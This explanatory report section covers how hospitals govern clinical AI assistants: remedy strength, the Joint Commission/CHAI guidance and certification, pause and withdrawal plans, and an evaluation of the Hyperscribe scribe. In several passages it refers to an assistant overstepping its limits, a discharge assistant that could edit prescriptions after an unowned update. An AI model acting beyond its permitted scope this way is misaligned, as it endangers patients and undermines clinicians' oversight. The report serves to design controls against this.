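A team that finds the right cause may still choose a weak remedy. To prevent this, investigators use the action hierarchy, which ranks remedies higher the less they depend on people's memory or vigilance. The VA's patient safety centre did the original work on the hierarchy's categories, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool*.

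The VA's National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS) counts changes to buildings, simpler processes, standard equipment and forcing functions among the stronger actions. TIPS (2004), a VA newsletter, defines a forcing function as a design that makes the correct action the only possible one. Intermediate actions include extra staff, software changes, redundancy and checklists. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016) lists training and new policies as weaker actions.

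The table applies these ranks to remedies for the two blood-thinner cases.

| Remedy | Likely rank | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses a twice-daily enoxaparin order for a patient with severe kidney disease | Stronger | It works even if everyone is distracted |
| The hospital removes the assistant's permission to write or edit orders | Stronger | The assistant can no longer take the action |
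| The software shows a warning that the doctor can dismiss | Intermediate | It is a software change, but the doctor has to read it |
| A second clinician signs the order | Intermediate at best | It adds redundancy only if that person checks the source independently |
| Managers send staff a memo | Weaker | Staff have to remember it |

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, wants at least one stronger or intermediate action for every root cause. Weaker actions are acceptable temporarily, so the hospital could send the memo today and change the software next month. The Minnesota Department of Health also advises teams to seek a senior leader's approval for each action, which would help if the vendor or another department has to make the change.

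Governance failures don't fit the hierarchy neatly. A rule that every assistant must have an owner is only a policy, and people forget policies. The hospital can make the rule much stronger by having the software block each update until the owner approves it. This would have held back the June update to the discharge assistant, whose owner had left in May. Authority failures between people are harder to prevent through design, but the screen could at least show the night doctor which staff may change the dose at that hour.

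A forcing function can also block a justified exception. Software that blocks every departure from the enoxaparin protocol will eventually block one that a patient needs, so a senior prescriber must be able to release the order and record the reason.

A high rank does not prove that a remedy works. Older federal safety advice recommended letting staff open only one patient's record at a time, which looks like a forcing function, to stop them writing orders for the wrong patient. A randomised trial and several other studies found no link between the number of open records and wrong-patient errors, and the experts who revised the advice dropped the limit, according to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*. They expanded the advice on displaying patients' photographs, which do not force staff to do anything but which studies had shown to reduce the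 risk of these errors.

### What the main guidance covers

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups, published joint guidance in September 2025. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements:

1. Rules for using AI and a structure for overseeing it
2. Privacy for patients, and openness with them about AI
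3. Secure data, with limits on how others may use it
4. Regular checks on how well the tools perform
5. Voluntary, anonymous reports of safety events that involve AI
6. A process for finding and reducing risks and biases
7. Training for the staff who use the tools

The first element deals most directly with authority. It says a hospital should name one or more people with technology expertise to lead its use of AI, and should keep its board informed. The fourth element says the hospital should identify who monitors the tools and specify the vendor's share of that work in the contract. The fifth says a designated person should handle AI safety events, and the hospital should report them to an independent body that conceals the hospital's identity. The seventh, on training in the proper use and limits of each tool, is the main element that deals with role.

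The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is voluntary, apart from the privacy laws it restates. It doesn't require a written definition of each tool's role or include a procedure for pausing a tool. The two organizations suggest checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with documentation. That is a reasonable way to prioritize checks, but a hospital could check documentation tools too rarely, since notes also influence treatment.

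CHAI (2026) released more detailed playbooks on 27 May, covering eight areas. The playbooks include decision rights, routes for escalation and override, prohibited uses, and criteria for retiring a tool, according to the slides in CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026).

The slides also present a risk tool with eleven ratings for patient safety. On one of them, an assistant gets the lowest risk rating if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it. This seems too generous, because in the Pakistani trial, physicians trained in AI did much worse when the advice they received contained errors, although they were free to reject it. A hospital should lower the rating only after it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch.

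In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification based on this work. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it is voluntary, is open to any healthcare organisation, and doesn't validate individual products. It also doesn't evaluate appropriate use cases, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). A certified hospital could therefore have a good committee and still use a note-drafting assistant for dosing decisions.

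Hackensack Meridian Health announced in July that it was the first organisation to earn the certificate, in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked a tool from the inventory and asked for the vendor contract, the data behind the hospital's evaluation and the hospital's risk assessment. The assessor then asked users whether they knew the tool existed and whether they followed it slavishly. One emergency nurse treated its output as another data point, like a white blood cell count.

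Talking to users is the best part of this method, because a role failure rarely appears in a contract. But the result depends on which tools the assessor picks. If a tenth of a hospital's tools had no owner, an assessor who traced one tool at random would miss the problem 90% of the time, and one who traced five would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The *SAFER Guides* (2025) are eight federal guides covering the electronic health record as a whole. They list recommended practices, including 16 high-priority ones, against which a hospital assesses itself. Hospitals in Medicare's programme for electronic records must attest each year that they have done this self-assessment, but they don't have to adopt the practices. The guides suit AI assistants better than their subject suggests, because they deal with how an organisation sets up and uses its software. *Revisions to the Safety Assurance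 Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)* attributes many safety problems to constant change in technology, clinical standards and regulation.

AHRQ's advice to hospitals comes with no certificate or attestation. It recommends defining what counts as an AI-related safety event, giving front-line staff a way to flag worrying outputs, and comparing a tool's performance with the vendor's figures. It addresses authority by advising hospitals to define who selects, reviews and monitors tools. It addresses role by recommending that clinicians learn when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene.

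| Guidance | Authority | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Named people for leadership, monitoring and safety events | Training in proper use and limits | Voluntary |
| CHAI's playbooks | Decision rights, escalation and override | Acceptable and prohibited uses | Voluntary |
| Joint Commission certification | Assesses the hospital's governance | Does not judge whether a use is appropriate | Voluntary |
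| *SAFER Guides* | Practices for the record system as a whole | Practices for the record system as a whole | Yearly self-assessment for Medicare; practices optional |
| AHRQ | Responsibility for selecting, reviewing and monitoring | Training in when to rely on a tool | Advice |

AHRQ may not be able to develop its advice much further. KFF Health News' *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (2026) reports that the agency told researchers in July 2026 that it was halting at least 104 grants, many on patient safety, and that it has lost about 75% of its staff since January 2025. Its new AI competition offers prizes for summarising medical evidence and building apps, according to TechTarget's *AHRQ launches $8M health AI competition*. Some of those apps may help hospitals plan their monitoring, but the competition sets no safety rules.

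### Pausing and withdrawing an assistant

A hospital needs to decide before launch what would make it pause an assistant. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends explicit go/no-go thresholds, and the Duke-Margolis white paper recommends a plan for pausing. The hospital still has to choose the numbers. Here is an invented plan for the discharge assistant, which is allowed to compare drug lists but not change them.

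| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pause at once | The assistant changes a prescription, even once |
| Pause after the monthly check | Pharmacists find six or more wrong comparisons in a random sample of 100 |
| Who may pause it | Any senior doctor, senior nurse or pharmacist on duty |
| Fallback | A pharmacist compares the lists by hand, and discharges wait if none is available |
| Who may restore it | The assistant's owner, with the chief pharmacist's agreement |
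| Conditions for return | Staff have found and fixed the cause, and the assistant has handled 150 test discharges without an error |

One unauthorised change is enough for the hospital to conclude, without a larger sample, that the assistant's permissions are wrong, because the assistant should have no means of making such a change.

For wrong comparisons, the threshold depends on how many errors the hospital accepts. At an accepted error rate of 2%, a sample of 100 would contain two errors on average, but six or more would occur by chance about once in five years of monthly checks. A threshold of four would cause a needless pause about every seven months, and staff would soon stop taking pauses seriously. If the true error rate rose to 8%, a threshold of six would trigger a pause at the first monthly check about 82% of the time.

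The same reasoning applies to the return test. An assistant that still got 2% of comparisons wrong would have about a 5% chance of passing 150 test cases without an error (0.98¹⁵⁰). Ten clean cases would be weak evidence, because the same assistant would pass that test 82% of the time. The test should also include several versions of the case that went wrong.

Incident reports would be a poor substitute for the monthly sample. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, point out that an assistant can deteriorate gradually as patients, data and workflows change, without any event that someone would report. They want hospitals to have a response ready for when the deterioration becomes clinically meaningful. Their proposed framework still needs testing.

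The hospital should also measure how well its fallback works. In November 2026 the agency that runs Medicare published a non-binding roadmap that would judge clinical AI by a "better than today" standard, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). By that standard, if tired pharmacists miss 5% of differences when checking by hand, pausing an assistant that misses 3% could make patients less safe. This is a good argument against pausing too readily, but only if the errors are equally serious. An assistant that misses fewer differences may still be worse if most of the ones it misses involve blood thinners.

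Sometimes the right decision is to withdraw the assistant permanently. NIST's *Manage*, part of a general American framework for AI risk, calls for a formal decision on whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its deployment should proceed. *Decommission*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, recommends a structured withdrawal to reduce the risk of unauthorised access, and notes that detailed records are important. For a hospital, this means closing the assistant's accounts and keeping its logs, since a patient may discover an error years later.

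### A scribe with a limited list of actions

Hyperscribe, an assistant made by the health-record company Canvas Medical, listens to a consultation and updates the patient's chart. Its design makes some of these controls easier to apply. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and how the company tests each new version.

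The software processes the conversation in short segments, each of which goes through four stages:

1. It turns the audio into a transcript that labels each speaker.
2. It picks out instructions, such as adding a diagnosis.
3. It fills in the details of each instruction, using standard medical codes.
4. It turns them into commands, the predefined actions that the health record can carry out.

The software's authority is limited to the commands on the list. But one of them, Prescribe, creates a medication order, so a hospital that approved the software only for notes would need to remove that command.

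When audit logging is on, the system records the prompts and responses at every stage, so engineers can see where an error entered. A clinician complained that the system had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The engineers traced such errors to vague instructions in the second stage. They rewrote those instructions to distinguish the patient, the clinician and the family, and switched to a transcription service that was better at recognising speakers. Complaints of this kind then fell to two. Because the engineers made both changes, it isn't clear which helped more.

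Staff can't explain every complaint from the logs. "Cross-patient data contamination" is one example of a complaint that needed longer investigation, and its cause was unclear. It sounds far more dangerous than a clumsy note, and a hospital would have good reason to pause the software until somebody understood it.

To test new versions of the software, Shah and colleagues assembled 823 cases, 736 from real visits by 168 patients and 87 synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 guides, two per case, for scoring notes on what they should contain. A guide counted as valid only if, in repeated runs, the note the clinician thought best scored higher than the one the clinician thought worst. Each version then wrote ten notes per case, and a language model scored them against the guides.

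| Version | Median score | Score at the top of the lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Latest AI models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came when the company switched to newer AI models. The three earlier rounds of engineering left the median almost unchanged. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that better models seem to have driven the gains more than prompts or structure did. This supports the view that hospitals should worry more about model quality and less about the arrangements around the model.

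The testing was still useful because it showed that three plausible improvements had little effect on the typical note, and that the company could use cheaper models for simple steps without lowering the scores. A hospital that relied on the vendor's release notes might have believed that every version was better than the last.

However, a test of note quality can't replace a review of permissions. If the discharge assistant's June update had gone through a test like this, its drug lists might have scored as well as before, and nobody would have noticed that it could now edit prescriptions.

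Feedback from practices using the software also improved. Between September and December 2025, error reports fell from 78.6% to 30.0% of comments, and positive remarks rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. There were only 107 comments in all, and those percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The comments came from early adopters, and clinicians who had given up on the software would have stopped commenting.

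The evaluation has other limits. Canvas paid for it, several of its authors work for the company, and it had no comparison group. The clinicians found treatment plans, including medication changes, especially hard to capture in a scoring guide, and mistakes there could do the most harm. The software completed 99.6% of its attempts to write a note, but a completed note can still be wrong. Nobody measured whether patients came to less harm.

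### Evidence that governance reduces harm

The wider evidence has the same gap. The Joint Commission and CHAI based their guidance on meetings, a survey of hospitals, existing frameworks and academic research. The guidance does not compare patient harm before and after a hospital adopted the seven elements, or between hospitals that follow them and hospitals that don't. The certification is only six months old. Shah and colleagues say real-world tests of AI governance are rare, and their own test measured notes.

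The case for these measures is therefore indirect. Some individual changes have evidence behind them, such as the traffic light that helped physicians resist wrong advice in a randomised trial. Others make sense because of how they work. For example, an assistant without permission to edit prescriptions can't edit them. The case is weakest for committees, policies and certificates, which may well help but depend on what people do with them. That the one-record limit failed is a good reason to check even the measures that seem obvious.

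The Joint Commission requires at least one measure for each corrective action. A process measure shows whether the hospital made the change, and an outcome measure shows whether the change worked. A hospital could pair the two as follows.

| Corrective action | Process measure | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|
| Block twice-daily enoxaparin in severe kidney disease | Share of test orders that the software blocks | Wrong doses given per 1,000 patients on enoxaparin |
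| Define the assistant's role | Share of assistants with a tested definition | Share of sampled requests outside the approved use |
| Appoint an owner | Share of updates the owner reviews before they go live | Unapproved changes found in an audit |
| Improve clinician review | Minutes available for each review | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Reduce skipped pharmacy checks | Pharmacy response time in the afternoon | Share of first doses given without a check |

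The number of incident reports is a bad way to judge whether corrective measures are working. A hospital that adds an AI category to its incident form and trains staff to use it should expect more reports, even if its assistants are becoming safer.

Injuries are usually too rare at a single hospital to show quickly whether a corrective measure worked. If assistants contribute to four serious injuries in an average year, the hospital would see two or fewer in about one year in four by chance alone. A manager who had just appointed an AI committee could easily mistake such a year for evidence that the committee was working. Wrong doses that reach the bedside are more common than injuries, so counting them shows a change sooner.

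A group of hospitals could get better evidence by introducing a measure ward by ward in random order, then comparing the wards that have it with those still waiting. This would delay the measure on some wards, which is hard to defend for something as simple as removing a dangerous permission. A staggered introduction seems well worth doing for a second sign-off, which takes up staff time and may not work.

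### What small hospitals can afford

All this costs money and staff time. The Hyperscribe testing used $25,334 of computing and 919 hours of clinicians' time. The cost that Shah and colleagues give for each scoring guide implies a rate of about $100 an hour, which puts the clinicians' time at roughly $92,000. Once the cases and guides exist, testing another version costs only about $3,600. A company can spread the initial cost over all its customers, but a 25-bed hospital would have to cover it alone.

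Conteh and colleagues count unequal governance capacity as one of four critical gaps in American hospitals. CHAI lists little IT support, overstretched compliance staff, high turnover and little bargaining power with vendors as difficulties for community health centres. Small hospitals often have the same problems.

CHAI suggests free templates, guidance scaled to small organisations and services shared with peers. The Joint Commission and CHAI also let hospitals use their existing quality and safety committees, and consider AI expertise ideal but not essential for the person in charge. The certification is aimed at critical access hospitals too, which are small and mostly rural, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

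Sharing work between hospitals is most effective for testing the model. If ten hospitals divided the 919 hours, each would contribute about 92. Sharing is less effective for assigning roles and authority, because no outside body can decide who on a particular ward may hold an order at night.

A small hospital could also run a much smaller test. With 40 local cases, two clinicians per case and 18 minutes for each review, writing the scoring guides would take 24 hours of clinician time. If the assistant made a certain error in 5% of cases, the test would have an 87% chance of including it at least once. For an error in 1% of cases, the chance would be only 33%, so the hospital would have to rely on the vendor or other hospitals to find rarer faults.

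Some of the strongest measures are among the easiest to carry out. If the vendor allows it, an administrator may be able to switch off an assistant's permission to write orders in a few minutes, without a benchmark or a new committee.
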